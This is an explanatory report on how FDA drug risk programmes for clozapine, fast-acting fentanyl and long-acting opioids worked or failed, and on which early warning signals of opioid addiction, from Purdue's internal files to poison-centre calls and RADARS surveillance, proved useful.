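Sarpatwari and colleagues interviewed 63 patients and caregivers about four restricted drugs, and 54% had trouble getting the drug for reasons unrelated to insurance. One woman on riociguat, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs that can cause birth defects, waited almost a month while she and her doctor signed forms and she looked for a certified pharmacist. Another patient's specialist was not in the programme, so she would have had to change doctors. Some disliked sending medical details to a drug company but felt they could not refuse, because refusing meant going without treatment.

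Many others found the programme reassuring or said it made no difference to their decision to take the drug, but about a third believed it existed to benefit the manufacturer or the doctor. All the patients had taken the drug within the previous two years, so the study missed anyone who gave up on getting it because of the paperwork. The burden on access is probably larger than these interviews suggest.

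Most of the 31 physicians in the companion study said the programmes had little effect on their practice, because they would have done the tests and counselling anyway. Twenty-eight of the 31 worked at academic medical centres. Several physicians thought the rules were more useful for doctors who rarely treat the disease, but one who saw many such patients admitted that his team would probably be less diligent without monthly checks. Another pointed out that the programme recorded whether a test took place but not whether it was done properly.

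### Clozapine, a programme the FDA ended

Clozapine is the only drug approved in the United States for schizophrenia that other drugs have failed to control. In the trial that led to its approval, 30% of these patients responded to it, compared with 4% on an older drug. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a steep fall in the white blood cells that fight infection. *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (Farchione, 2024) cites a 1977 Finnish study of patients without regular blood tests, in which 7 of the 16 who developed the condition died. With regular tests, doctors can stop the drug in time. About 1% of patients still develop severe neutropenia, but at most 6% of those die.

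Patients therefore needed a blood test every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six months, and every four weeks after that. Under the shared programme of 2015, pharmacists had to get authorisation each time they dispensed the drug. The system was supposed to refuse unless the doctor was certified, the patient was enrolled, and either a recent blood count was high enough or the doctor had explicitly accepted the risk.

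The clozapine programme never worked as designed. Within about three months of its launch, technical faults were keeping patients from their medicine, and the FDA let pharmacies dispense it without the checks. In 2016 the drug's makers estimated that 52% of patients would go without clozapine if the system required a current blood count. The FDA never enforced that rule, and after a relaunch failed in November 2021, it stopped enforcing the other main requirements.

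As a result, the FDA could not tell how much the programme had improved safety. Insurance records showed that doctors did test patients' blood, but less often than the label required. About one in five patients had no blood count in the first six months, when the risk is highest, and typical patients had two or three tests a month instead of four.

In two votes, each 14 to 1, the FDA's advisers found the pharmacy check and the compulsory training unnecessary. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024) record that some members expected a few patients to miss tests without the programme, but accepted this in exchange for better access to clozapine. Others worried that the attention to neutropenia distracted doctors from the drug's other dangers, such as severe constipation and heart inflammation. The member who voted to keep the pharmacy check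 wanted a simpler version for the first 18 weeks, when most cases of neutropenia occur. That seems a reasonable compromise, provided the system for the check worked reliably.

On 24 February 2025, the FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part in the clozapine programme, according to FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025), and the programme formally ended on 13 June. The FDA (2025) said it ended the programme because doctors now understand the risk better than they did in 1989, the label is enough to manage it, and the programme could block treatment. The FDA still recommends the same blood tests.

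Losing access to a drug can do more harm than the side effect. In a two-year trial of patients at high risk of suicide, 24% of those on clozapine attempted suicide or were hospitalised to prevent an attempt, compared with 32% of those on olanzapine, another antipsychotic. If 100 such patients switch from clozapine to olanzapine because of paperwork, about eight more of them will have one of these crises. About one in 100 patients who take clozapine with regular blood tests will develop severe neutropenia, and most who develop it survive.

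Nobody knows how many people the programme kept from treatment. The FDA first estimated that full enforcement could have delayed or withheld clozapine for more than 45,000 patients a year. It later withdrew that estimate and instead stated that exceptions to the rules had given 64,208 patients access (FDA, 2024). *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia* reports testimony from patients, families and clinicians that delays had led to hospital stays and suicide attempts, but this testimony can't show how often that happened.

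Prescribing data since the clozapine programme ended in 2025 are only limited evidence of whether it had been a barrier to prescribing. In *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*, Preusch, Hill and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of 201,335 adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder. The rate of new prescriptions did not jump immediately, but its average rose from 9.9 to 15.0 per 10,000 patients a month. The number of new prescriptions fell slightly, from 154 to 140 a month, because the number of patients in the data shrank. If the patients who dropped out of the data were less likely to need clozapine, the rate could have risen without any change in doctors' behaviour. Even after the programme ended, only about 7% of patients had a clozapine prescription, so it was at most one barrier among several.

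### What these programmes rely on

An FDA risk programme depends on someone controlling access to the drug. Patients already needed a doctor and a pharmacist to get thalidomide or clozapine, so the FDA could attach conditions to prescribing and dispensing. The programme also depends on measuring exposure. Pharmacies record how much of a drug they dispense and to whom, which provides the denominator for a rate of harm. When clozapine's registry filled with duplicate and incomplete entries, its makers could no longer confirm reports of severe neutropenia.

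The harm must also be measurable. A pharmacist can check the result of a pregnancy test or a blood count in seconds. There is no equivalent test for addiction, which made the two opioid programmes harder to run and to judge.

Finally, the FDA needs a maker that it can hold to account. By law, the company that holds a drug's approval is responsible for the programme. The FDA can penalise the company for breaking the terms or, as a last resort, take the drug off the market. That threat is weaker when patients already rely on the product. For example, the FDA suspended a rule that could have cut off half of clozapine's patients.

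## Did the opioid risk programmes work?

The FDA's two opioid programmes had disappointing and mostly unmeasured results. The programme for fast-acting fentanyl probably reduced one kind of dangerous prescribing, but a lot of it continued. The programme for long-acting opioids covered far more patients, but nobody knows whether it prevented any addiction or overdoses, and neither the FDA nor the drugs' makers could tell five years after it began.

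### Voluntary training for long-acting opioids

Long-acting opioids, such as extended-release oxycodone and morphine, treat severe pain that needs medication around the clock. Because these drugs carried a higher risk of addiction, overdose and death than short-acting versions, the FDA required a REMS for them in 2012. It was meant to reduce those harms while preserving patients' access to pain relief.

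The main component was optional training for doctors, who could go on prescribing without it. The makers paid accredited education providers to design and teach the courses from the FDA's outline. The makers also had to supply patient leaflets, tell prescribers about the courses and send the FDA regular assessments.

*Evaluation of the Extended-Release/Long-Acting Opioid Prescribing Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (Heyward, Olson and colleagues, 2019) examined 9,739 pages of FDA documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The FDA wanted 60% of an estimated 320,000 prescribers to take a course within four years. By 2016, 88,316 had done so, or 27.6%. The drug makers blamed competition from other opioid courses, confusion about which courses counted, and doctors who finished a course but skipped the final evaluation. They had promised a publicity campaign after the second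 year, but had not run one by the five-year assessment.

The FDA judged the programme on eight elements, including prescribers' knowledge, patients' knowledge, overdoses and other harms, and access to the drugs. In its reviews of the three-year and four-year assessments, it found the data good enough to evaluate only two: how many prescribers had enrolled, and whether the courses followed the rules. Both are process measures, so the FDA could not tell from them whether the courses had changed how doctors treated patients.

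### Why the surveys could not answer the question

The makers tried to measure what doctors had learned by surveying about 300 who had taken a course and a similar number who had not. After three years, the trained doctors answered 84.6% of the questions correctly and the others 79.7%. A year later the gap was again about five points.

This gap is weak evidence that the courses taught anything, because the makers had not tested the trained doctors beforehand. Doctors who sign up for an optional course on opioid safety may well already know more about the subject. The respondents also chose to take part. The makers invited 20,216 prescribers to the four-year survey and received 631 complete responses, with pain specialists overrepresented.

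The control group was also flawed, because 108 of the 331 doctors recruited to represent untrained prescribers said they had taken a course. The makers could exclude those doctors, but only by relying on their memory of which courses counted, and many doctors found that confusing. The FDA eventually asked the makers to drop the survey because the comparison was not meaningful.

Even a perfect study would have measured only knowledge, which had little room to improve. The FDA and the makers had set 80% as the mark for adequate understanding, and the untrained doctors already met it.

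The patient survey was no more useful. Its response rate fell from 21.5% in the second year to 3.4% in the fifth, and the patients who replied were better educated and more likely to be white than typical users of the drugs.

### Prescriptions were already falling

The makers could point to falling prescriptions for long-acting opioids, and to fewer fatal overdoses in Florida, Oregon and Washington, although the documents do not explain why those three states were chosen. But the FDA found that prescribing and harms had both been declining since before the programme began.

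The programme covered long-acting opioids but not yet short-acting ones. By the five-year assessment, prescriptions had fallen by 6.9% for long-acting opioids and by 15.6% for short-acting ones. If the courses had been the main cause, prescriptions for the covered drugs should have fallen more. The comparison does not rule out a smaller effect, since a course on opioid safety could make a doctor more careful with both kinds of drug. States were also expanding prescription monitoring during these years, and new prescribing standards were coming in.

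The FDA's own assessment was also inconclusive. The agency saw little evidence that the programme had changed safety outcomes, but no proof that it had been ineffective, according to *Opioid REMS* (2016) in the trade publication Pink Sheet.

### Certification for fast-acting fentanyl

The fentanyl programme was much stricter. It covered lozenges, tablets and sprays that deliver fentanyl quickly through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved these products only for sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who are "opioid-tolerant" because they already take other opioids around the clock. Fentanyl is 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine, and even a normal dose can fatally suppress breathing in people without this tolerance.

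Gentler measures had already failed to prevent deaths. FDA (2018), a briefing for the agency's advisers, recounts that the first two products for cancer pain came with education and monitoring plans, but by 2008 there were reports of deaths among patients who had taken fentanyl for migraine or back pain. The advisers voted 17 to 3 against approving one of the products for pain unrelated to cancer, and called for doctors and patients to be registered.

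Under the REMS, which started in March 2012, doctors had to take training and enrol before they could prescribe the drugs to outpatients. Pharmacies needed certification, and distributors could supply only certified pharmacies. Each patient had to sign an agreement with the doctor acknowledging the risks, and the doctor had ten working days after the first prescription to submit it. Until the agreement arrived, the patient could receive at most three prescriptions. Pharmacies checked these conditions automatically through the computer system they used for insurance claims.

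The automatic check could confirm that the doctor was enrolled and the form was on file, but not that the patient was opioid-tolerant. For that, the programme relied on the doctor, who had to declare on the form, "My patient is opioid tolerant." In November 2013, after doctors and makers complained that the form restricted clinical judgement, the programme replaced this with a declaration that the doctor understood what opioid tolerance was. A trained doctor could truthfully sign the new declaration for any patient, tolerant or not. The FDA later acknowledged that it did not know how the change had affected prescribing.

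### What doctors knew and what they did

Surveys suggested that the training had taught prescribers the risks, but prescription records suggested that many patients without opioid tolerance still received the drugs. *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019) found that after five years, 91.8% of the prescribers surveyed knew the drugs were unsafe for these patients. In the four-year assessment, however, the makers' analysis of prescription records classed 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) as not tolerant. The FDA's briefing puts the share from the same assessment at up to 42%, and later analyses of individual products ranged from 34.6% to 55.4%. The exact share is uncertain, and the FDA asked the makers to check that their method identified tolerance correctly, but on any of these figures thousands of patients were at risk.

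Some doctors knew the rules but made exceptions. In the four-year survey, 106 of 310 prescribers said they gave the drugs to opioid-tolerant patients for chronic pain unrelated to cancer. This is legal, but the FDA did not approve the drugs for that use. The prescribers' most common reasons were that the drugs worked well, that they worked fast and that other medicines had failed. More training would probably not have changed these doctors' minds. The FDA told its advisers that "knowledge may not translate into appropriate prescribing practices".

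The makers could suspend doctors, and their rules listed prescribing to a non-tolerant patient as a violation. In five years they reported no such violation and removed no one for inappropriate prescribing. They looked for violations in sources such as call-centre reports and the programme's own database. The four-year assessment therefore reported both that half the patients were not tolerant and that the makers had detected no improper prescribing.

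### What changed when the fentanyl programme began

Rollman's figures show how much unsafe prescribing remained, but they can't show how much there would have been without the programme. For that, the best evidence is an analysis of Medicare prescriptions from 2010 to 2014 by Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*. They used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the months before a policy and tests whether the later months depart from it. In its simplest form:

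*Y*ₜ = *a* + *bt* + *cD*ₜ + *d*(*t* − *T*)*D*ₜ

Here *Y*ₜ is the prescribing rate in month *t*, *T* is the month the programme started, and *D*ₜ is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. *b* is the existing trend, *c* is the immediate jump, and *d* is the change in the trend afterwards.

Fentanyl prescribing dropped by 26.7% when the programme began, while opioid prescribing in general did not change. Fentanyl prescribing had been falling by 1% a month before the programme, but the trend afterwards was a rise of 2% a month, driven by increases that began about a year in. By the end, it was back near its old level, although fewer doctors were prescribing the drugs.

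The rebound coincided with rapid growth in sales of Subsys, a fentanyl spray. Fleischman and colleagues cite reports that its maker, Insys, marketed it aggressively and helped doctors and patients through the programme's paperwork. In 2019 a federal jury convicted Insys executives in a scheme to bribe practitioners to prescribe the spray. A company that profits from sales can evidently reduce a restriction to paperwork by having its staff help customers complete it.

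The effect on safety lasted longer. Before the programme, about 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known opioid tolerance. That share initially fell by 22.5% (about six percentage points), then by around 2% a month. This is the strongest evidence that either opioid programme worked.

It is also compatible with the makers' much higher figure of 51%, because the makers used a stricter test of opioid tolerance and so counted more patients as unsafe. Fleischman and colleagues counted patients as tolerant if their average dose was high enough over any of five periods, from the previous week to the previous 90 days. The makers required a sufficient dose every day for at least the seven days immediately before the fentanyl prescription.

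The programme was poor at distinguishing patients who were meant to have the drugs from those who were not. Prescribing initially fell by about 27% both for patients with a recent cancer diagnosis and for those without one, so some of the reduction may have harmed people in severe cancer pain. Nationally, the number of patients receiving the drugs fell from 24,000 in 2010 to 5,000 in 2017. The FDA could not tell whether caution, insurance rules or the burden of the programme caused the decline.

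### Why the problems went uncorrected

The HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's internal watchdog, examined both programmes in *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020). It concluded that such programmes were poorly suited to addressing the opioid crisis quickly, partly because they relied on educating prescribers, which takes time. It also identified several more specific failures.

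**Late reviews.** The FDA aimed to review each assessment within six months, but it took about a year to respond to the three-year assessment of the long-acting programme. When it told the makers that their methods were inadequate, their next assessment was due in five weeks, so they used the same methods again. The FDA then held back its comments on that assessment until it had reviewed the following one, so the makers could not fix problems in their four-year assessment until the sixth year.

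Some opioid makers funded courses about the drugs' risks while promoting the drugs deceptively. The FDA told the watchdog that the makers had made a good-faith effort to meet the programmes' requirements. A company could make that effort and still promote its drugs deceptively, because the requirements were mostly to provide courses and file assessments.

Each programme combined results from many products. This reduced paperwork, but the FDA could not tell whether one fentanyl product was responsible for most of the unsafe prescribing. It had to ask for separate figures, which showed that the problem affected every product.

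**Poor records of harm.** The makers' data covered 291 deaths associated with the fentanyl products. The watchdog reported that as many as 57% of these may have involved unapproved uses, but its notes show that only 3.9% definitely did, while the reason for the prescription was unknown in 53.5%. The FDA had also found that abuse of the drugs, adjusted for the number of prescriptions, was rising despite the programme, but later realised that those figures were inflated. The watchdog maintains that this did not invalidate the FDA's conclusions at the time, but the reported rise is now poor evidence that the programme failed.

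**Weak enforcement.** The FDA can fine a maker up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, or $10 million if violations continue. It can also declare a drug misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell. By September 2019, it had not found a violation in either opioid programme. Missing a goal was not necessarily a violation, and the FDA usually responded by modifying the programme. The watchdog thought the existing penalties were impractical for minor breaches and could cut patients off from drugs they needed, so it wanted the FDA to seek a simpler power to issue fines.

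### Replacing the goal

The FDA changed the long-acting programme in September 2018. According to Pink Sheet's *Opioid REMS Increases Nearly Six-Fold As US FDA Adds Immediate-Release Products*, the number of products covered rose from 62 to 347. The FDA also replaced the programme's goal of reducing addiction, overdose and death with the goal of educating health workers and informing patients about their part in treatment.

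The change had a reasonable motive. So many policies were affecting opioid use that the FDA could not isolate the effect of one voluntary course, and nobody can be held to account for meeting a goal that cannot be measured. But under the new goal, the programme could succeed without preventing any overdoses. The FDA had also told the makers to stop comparing safety before and after the programme began, saying that the data were now meant for monitoring trends. Heyward and colleagues argue that the FDA should have demanded better studies instead.

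The FDA and the watchdog also disagreed about whether to make training compulsory. In 2016 the FDA's advisers voted almost unanimously for compulsory training. The FDA decided against it because enforcement would require a restricted system like the one for fentanyl, on a far larger scale. Pink Sheet's *FDA's Opioid REMS Review Puts Brakes On Mandatory Education Push* reports that FDA reviewers estimated the system would involve at least 320,000 prescribers and 21 million prescriptions. The watchdog replied that the FDA could reduce the burden by accepting training that most states already required for a medical licence.

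The FDA was right to worry about patients' access to treatment, as the clozapine programme showed. The evidence that compulsory training would have helped is also weak, since every certified fentanyl prescriber had completed such training and many still prescribed unsafely.

### Where the programmes stand in 2026

The FDA rebuilt the fentanyl programme in December 2020. Doctors must now document opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and each outpatient must join a registry that helps the FDA monitor misuse, addiction and overdose. This addressed the main weakness of the original design, but there was little time to find out how well it worked. FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines* (2024) explains that the makers decided, without a request from the FDA, to end production of all these products in September 2024, when fewer than 150 patients were still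 taking them. The programme will formally remain in place as long as the products keep their approvals.

The opioid training programme is still running, and the FDA updated its course outline in March (FDA, 2026). The FDA once considered making the courses compulsory because the voluntary system had failed to curb excess prescriptions and overdoses, according to Pink Sheet's *Opioid Prescriber Education Program May Become Mandatory*. The courses remain voluntary, but FDA's *Opioid Analgesic Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* notes that a separate 2023 law requires anyone registering to prescribe controlled drugs, or renewing a registration, to have had eight hours of training on addiction. The programme's courses can count towards this. Since March 2025, makers have also had to give pharmacies, on request, prepaid envelopes in which patients can return unused opioids.

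The HHS Office of Inspector General has closed all four of its recommendations, according to its online tracker, *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*. In April 2024 it recorded that the FDA had adopted the recommendation to use the fentanyl registry to look for risky prescribing, and it accepted an unspecified alternative to compulsory training. In March 2025 it recorded that the FDA had improved its reviews and sought stronger enforcement powers. The tracker does not show whether Congress granted those powers.

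### The study that could have measured the effect

After the three-year assessment, the FDA suggested a study comparing doctors who took a course with doctors who did not, before and after the training. This would have come much closer to showing whether the programmes worked, but the drug makers had not done it by 2017. One obstacle was that the education providers did not tell them who had taken the courses, according to Pink Sheet's *Opioid Continuing Education Rules Hamper REMS Assessments*.

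With a list of names and training dates, researchers could have looked up each doctor's prescriptions for a year before and a year after the course. They could then have linked the patients to records of overdoses, addiction treatment and deaths. The estimated effect would be the change among trained doctors minus the change among untrained doctors over the same period:

effect = (trained after − trained before) − (untrained after − untrained before)

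Suppose trained doctors cut the share of new patients they started on too high a dose from 20% to 14%, while untrained doctors cut it from 22% to 19%. The share fell by six percentage points for trained doctors and three for untrained doctors, so the estimated effect of the training is a reduction of three points. Subtracting the untrained doctors' change removes the influence of any new law or news story that affected both groups equally.

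This design would still mislead if the doctors who signed up were already becoming more cautious. A randomised experiment would solve that problem, and the FDA raised the possibility of one in its review of the four-year assessment. The makers could have run it without forcing anyone to take a course or keeping anyone out, by sending their promised publicity to a random half of prescribers first. If the publicity raised the share who took a course from 20% to 40%, and affected prescribing only through the course, any difference in prescribing between the two halves would be due to the extra 20%. Dividing that difference by 0.2 would give the effect per doctor persuaded to take the course.

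Most of the necessary data already existed. Fleischman and colleagues identified individual prescribers in Medicare records by their registration numbers and linked patients' prescriptions to their other medical claims. The data lacked a list of who had been trained, which the FDA could have required as a condition of the programme in 2012.

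## Which warning signals of opioid addiction worked, and which failed?

The earliest useful warnings about the painkiller OxyContin were in its maker's own files, and the company did not act on them for years. Public monitoring systems were slow, covered the wrong places or could not distinguish between opioid brands. Poison-centre calls and surveys of people entering treatment gave better information, but mostly after the epidemic was well under way. The studies that the FDA ordered to measure addiction among long-term patients did not lead to a label change until 2025, 29 years after OxyContin went on sale.

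### What Purdue knew

Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, in 1996. Three of its executives later said that they learned of the drug's growing abuse only in 2000. *Origins of an Epidemic* (Meier, 2018) describes a confidential Justice Department report in which federal prosecutors concluded that the executives had known about it earlier.

The prosecutors found that from 1997 to 1999, sales representatives used the words "street value", "crush" or "snort" in 117 notes about visits to medical professionals. A search for those words would have found all the notes, but a manager who read a few notes a week might have seen no pattern, because 117 is not many for a national sales force over three years. In 1996, a company scientist had also looked online and found drug users discussing MS Contin, Purdue's older slow-release morphine, as a source of morphine.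 During one short period in 1999, officials learned of a pharmacy robbery, patients arrested for altering prescriptions, and a man who told police he preferred to crush and sniff the tablets.

Another warning contradicted the drug's main selling point. The FDA, relying on a theory rather than trials, had allowed Purdue to state that slow release was "believed to reduce" OxyContin's appeal to drug abusers. In 1998, a Canadian study found that MS Contin, a slow-release morphine, had the highest street price of any prescription opioid in Vancouver. A tablet that cost $1 in a pharmacy sold for up to $40 on the street. Purdue neither sent the study to the FDA nor told its sales representatives about it. A spokesman later said that the company had no duty to report the study and thought it unimportant, since everyone knew that people could abuse morphine. This defence is weak because the study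 was evidence about slow-release opioids, which Purdue was promoting as less attractive to abusers.

Some employees raised concerns. One representative testified that when he warned a manager about a doctor's office full of drug seekers, the manager told him his job was to sell drugs. After police arrested a Florida doctor for illegal prescribing, an executive suggested a crisis plan, but the chief executive did not want to "overreact".

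Most of this comes from prosecutors, and it was never tested at trial. Defence lawyers argued that the executives had not known of significant abuse before 2000. In 2007, the company pleaded guilty to a felony for misrepresenting OxyContin's risks of addiction and abuse. The executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours for which they were responsible as company officers, without being accused of wrongdoing.

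According to GAO's *Prescription Drugs* (2003), a report by Congress's auditors, Purdue's sales representatives also received regular lists of which doctors prescribed OxyContin and how often. Purdue used these lists from the launch to decide which doctors to visit. It did not tell its staff until autumn 2002 to look for 11 signs of possible abuse, such as a sudden change in a doctor's prescribing or many patients who paid in cash. Within a year, it had referred 39 doctors and other health professionals to the authorities. Purdue could have started the same search several years earlier.

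Predicting where abuse would start proved harder. In 2001, Purdue began a programme to identify likely "hot spots", but it gave up the next year after concluding that nearly two-thirds of the chosen counties had no abuse. Whether the programme failed depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Being right one time in three is quite good if a warning leads only to a few calls to local pharmacists, but not nearly good enough if it leads to supplies being cut off.

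### Reports sent to the FDA

The FDA's main source of safety information after approval has traditionally been spontaneous reports, which it keeps in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). The National Academies' *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017) explains that a drug's maker must pass on a report within 15 days if the harm is both serious and unexpected. It can send other reports quarterly for the first three years and yearly after that. Because addiction is a known risk of opioids, many reports of it probably did not count as unexpected and could wait. Doctors and patients may also report directly, but they rarely do.

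Regulators can mistake a shortage of reports for safety. The FDA later explained that when it judged OxyContin's potential for abuse in 1995, it relied partly on the record of MS Contin, which doctors had used since 1987 "without significant reports of abuse and misuse". Yet in June 2000, Purdue's vice-president of marketing wrote that he had heard about abuse "all the time and from everywhere" while managing MS Contin sales in the Midwest. He may have heard some of this after the FDA approved OxyContin. Even so, the FDA could not infer much from the lack of reports, because few people were likely to send them.

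*Variation in adverse drug events of opioids in the United States* (Liu, McCall and Piper, 2023) counted 159,441 reports about oxycodone from 2006 to 2021, and 47% of them mentioned drug dependence. By then the FDA had known about the problem for years, so these reports are evidence that the database could record addiction, but not that it gave early warning.

### The proportional reporting ratio

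FAERS does not record how many people take each drug, so analysts cannot use it alone to calculate a rate of harm. They can compare the harm's share of one drug's reports with its share of other drugs' reports. This is called disproportionality analysis, and a common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]

Here *a* is the number of reports about the drug that mention the harm, and *b* is the number that do not. *c* and *d* are the same counts for the comparison drugs. If 30 of 1,000 reports about a new painkiller mention dependence, compared with 200 of 20,000 reports about other drugs, the shares are 3% and 1%. The ratio is therefore 3, which would be a signal worth investigating.

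The result depends on the comparison drugs. Suppose instead that half of the 20,000 comparison reports are about other opioids, and that 3% of these also mention dependence. The comparison group now has 300 dependence reports from the opioids and 100 from the other drugs. Together these make up 2% of the comparison reports, so the ratio falls to 1.5. If all the comparison drugs are equally addictive opioids, 600 of the 20,000 reports mention dependence and the ratio is 1, so the signal disappears even though the new painkiller is as dangerous as before.

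The ratio also cannot show that a problem is growing in step with sales. If a drug's sales double and reports of every kind double too, the ratio stays the same even though twice as many people are harmed.

*Pharmacovigilance Signals of the Opioid Epidemic over 10 Years* (Chiappini, Vickers-Smith and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to six opioids, using reports from 2003 to 2018. In FAERS, the ratio for oxycodone and "drug dependence" was 11.5, even though the comparison drugs were other opioids. For "substance dependence", a nearly identical term, it was 53.9, so an analyst's estimate of the signal's strength could depend heavily on which term they checked. Dependence was also significantly more common in reports on opioids as a group than in reports on benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. Benzodiazepines cause dependence too, so a comparison with ordinary medicines would probably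 have shown a larger difference.

Publicity or lawsuits can also produce a high ratio. In an extreme example, *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* examined reports linking tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug, to the death of bone tissue. The reporting odds ratio, a measure closely related to the PRR, was 157.9 across all reports, and 84.5% of the cases were coded as coming from lawyers. Among reports from health professionals, the ratio was 6.3, which is still a signal but a much weaker one. Lawsuits may also have inflated the opioid figures, since Liu and colleagues found that patients, not health professionals, submitted most reports about oxycodone.

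### Sales as a denominator and as a warning

To account for how much of each opioid was in use, Liu and colleagues used the shipment data that companies must report to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) for controlled drugs. They divided each opioid's share of harm reports by its share of the total amount shipped, adjusted for strength. A ratio above 1 meant that a drug's share of reports was larger than its share of shipments. Oxycodone's ratio stayed at around 1, and methadone's was below 0.2.

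The highest ratio from 2017 to 2021 was 60.6, for meperidine, an older opioid that made up less than 1% of shipments. But the reaction reported most often was allergy, so the ratio is not evidence that meperidine is unusually addictive. The method also compares drugs only with one another, so all the ratios would stay the same if every opioid became twice as harmful. The weight of a drug shipped is a poor measure of how many patients take it, because one person on a high dose can use as much of it as 20 people on a low dose.

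Rising sales can themselves be a warning. GAO's figures show that OxyContin prescriptions rose 23-fold, from about 317,000 in 1996 to 7.2 million in 2002. The DEA, which limits how much oxycodone a manufacturer can obtain each year, noticed the rise. It had granted Purdue's requests for increases in the first several years, but then began asking Purdue to justify them and later allowed less than the company wanted.

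This is one of the few cases in which a timely signal led an agency to restrict supply, but the DEA had difficulty deciding how far to go. It had no direct measure of how much OxyContin patients legitimately needed, and it could not tell from sales alone whether people finally had their pain under control or were addicted.

### Emergency visits and death records

The Drug Abuse Warning Network (DAWN), a federal system, estimated how many emergency-department visits involved drug abuse. Hospitals in 21 metropolitan areas volunteered data from samples of patient records. GAO found that the estimates came about a year late, usually did not identify brands and could not cover rural areas. The network therefore missed the rural parts of states such as Maine, Kentucky and West Virginia, where OxyContin abuse was reportedly most common at first.

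The DEA instead relied mainly on reports from its own field offices. From these it located the early outbreaks in eight states, and by July 2002 it had learned of problems in almost half the country. Field reports are fast and specific, but they cannot show whether a state has more abuse or just better policing. Medical board records were also limited. Four state boards told GAO that they could not say how many complaints about doctors involved OxyContin, because they did not sort complaints by drug.

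Death certificates cover the whole country and record the most serious harm, but in the 2000s national figures took about four years to appear. Even a complete count of deaths would not have shown how many involved OxyContin, because oxycodone shared a code with several other drugs. Methadone was the only prescription opioid with its own code.

### How well poison-centre calls predicted deaths

Poison centres advise people who have swallowed or injected something dangerous, and the doctors treating them. Centre staff record the exact product, and the data can be available within an hour. In *Using Poison Center Exposure Calls to Predict Methadone Poisoning Deaths*, Dasgupta, Davis and colleagues (2012) compared calls about methadone with death certificates in 29 states for 2006 and 2007. The number of calls explained 77% of the variation in deaths between states.

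Part of that link is due to population, since California will have more calls and more deaths than Wyoming even if calls are a poor warning signal. But after the researchers adjusted for population, a state with 10% more calls still had about 7% more deaths. Their model, fitted to 2006 data, also predicted states' deaths in 2007 well, with an *R*² of 0.79. Death certificates that didn't specify the drug did not seriously affect the result. When the researchers counted every death from an unspecified narcotic as a methadone death, calls still explained 73% of the variation.

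This shows that calls can indicate where deaths are common, but not that they can predict a change, which is what an early-warning system most needs to do. States with many deaths one year usually have many the next, so a good prediction for 2007 was possible without any new information from the calls. Between the two years, calls rose from 1.4 to 1.6 per 100,000 people, while the death rate stayed at 1.8. Two years of data are too few to tell whether the rise was a false alarm or ordinary fluctuation.

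The calls were also a poor direct count of deaths. Only 1.6% of them, roughly 67, ended in a known death, while death certificates recorded 5,137. Callers were younger than the people who died, and a larger share were female. A sample this unrepresentative can still be useful if its bias stays about the same over time.

### RADARS and its industry funding

Purdue responded to the lack of reliable data by creating the Researched Abuse, Diversion and Addiction-Related Surveillance system (RADARS), as part of a risk plan it submitted to the FDA in 2001. Denver's public hospital authority later ran it. The system combines several partial sources, on the assumption that people who hide their drug use from one may show up in another. Dart (2013), in *Postmarketing Surveillance of Prescription Drug Abuse*, lists these:

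- 53 poison centres;
- two surveys of people entering treatment, through 125 practices and 73 opioid treatment programmes;
- 280 investigators who report cases of drugs being diverted to the illegal market;
- 2,000 college students, surveyed three times a year;
- a website where people report street prices.

RADARS released its figures three months after the end of each quarter, including locations and often specific products. It calculated two rates, cases per head of population and cases per person who had filled a prescription for the drug, which can differ considerably. From 2009 to 2012, abuse of one form of buprenorphine, an opioid used to treat addiction, rose slightly per head of population but sharply per patient, so the number of patients must have been falling while the number of cases was not. The population rate is better for judging the total burden on society, and the patient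 rate for judging how risky the product is relative to its use.

Drug companies pay for the system through subscriptions. In *Post-Marketing Surveillance*, Cicero, who sat on the system's scientific advisory board, put the number of subscribers at 14. The hospital authority owns all the data and restricts how subscribers can use them, which makes it hard for a company to suppress an unwelcome result. Some conflict of interest remains, because the system depends on its subscribers and so has a reason to study the products and questions they care about. But Purdue's own files were worse in this respect, because outsiders could not see them.

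The surveys of people entering treatment recorded what people took next and why, which counts of calls and deaths could not. In 2010, Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush and so harder to abuse. Cicero describes a drop in OxyContin abuse and a shift towards heroin among people in treatment. This is substitution, in which dependent users move to another product when one is restricted. A regulator who watched only OxyContin figures would have thought the new version was a success. About 75% of those surveyed reported using opioids to treat their own psychiatric problems, and 85% to "escape from life", and the new version did not change those reasons.

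Cicero concludes that surveillance systems are good at finding risks but "not useful for dealing with the problem". This undervalues the surveys, which revealed an important side effect of a safety measure, but no surveillance system includes the power to act on what it finds.

### What online forums showed

Online forums can give very early warning, as Purdue's scientist discovered in 1996, but the amount of discussion is a poor measure of harm. RADARS began monitoring the web systematically in 2014. In *Online Conversation Monitoring to Understand the Opioid Epidemic*, Black, Margolin and colleagues (2020) collected about five million posts about four opioids from 2015 to 2018 and had trained coders read a sample. Only 2.4% of the 24,837 posts they analysed mentioned addiction, so counting mentions of a drug's name would mostly have counted posts that didn't mention addiction.

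Posts about fentanyl increased more than tenfold in late 2017 and 2018. Deaths from fentanyl were rising, but so was publicity about its dangers, and it was impossible to tell from the number of posts how much each contributed to the increase. US opioid deaths of all kinds rose by only about 13% between 2016 and 2017.

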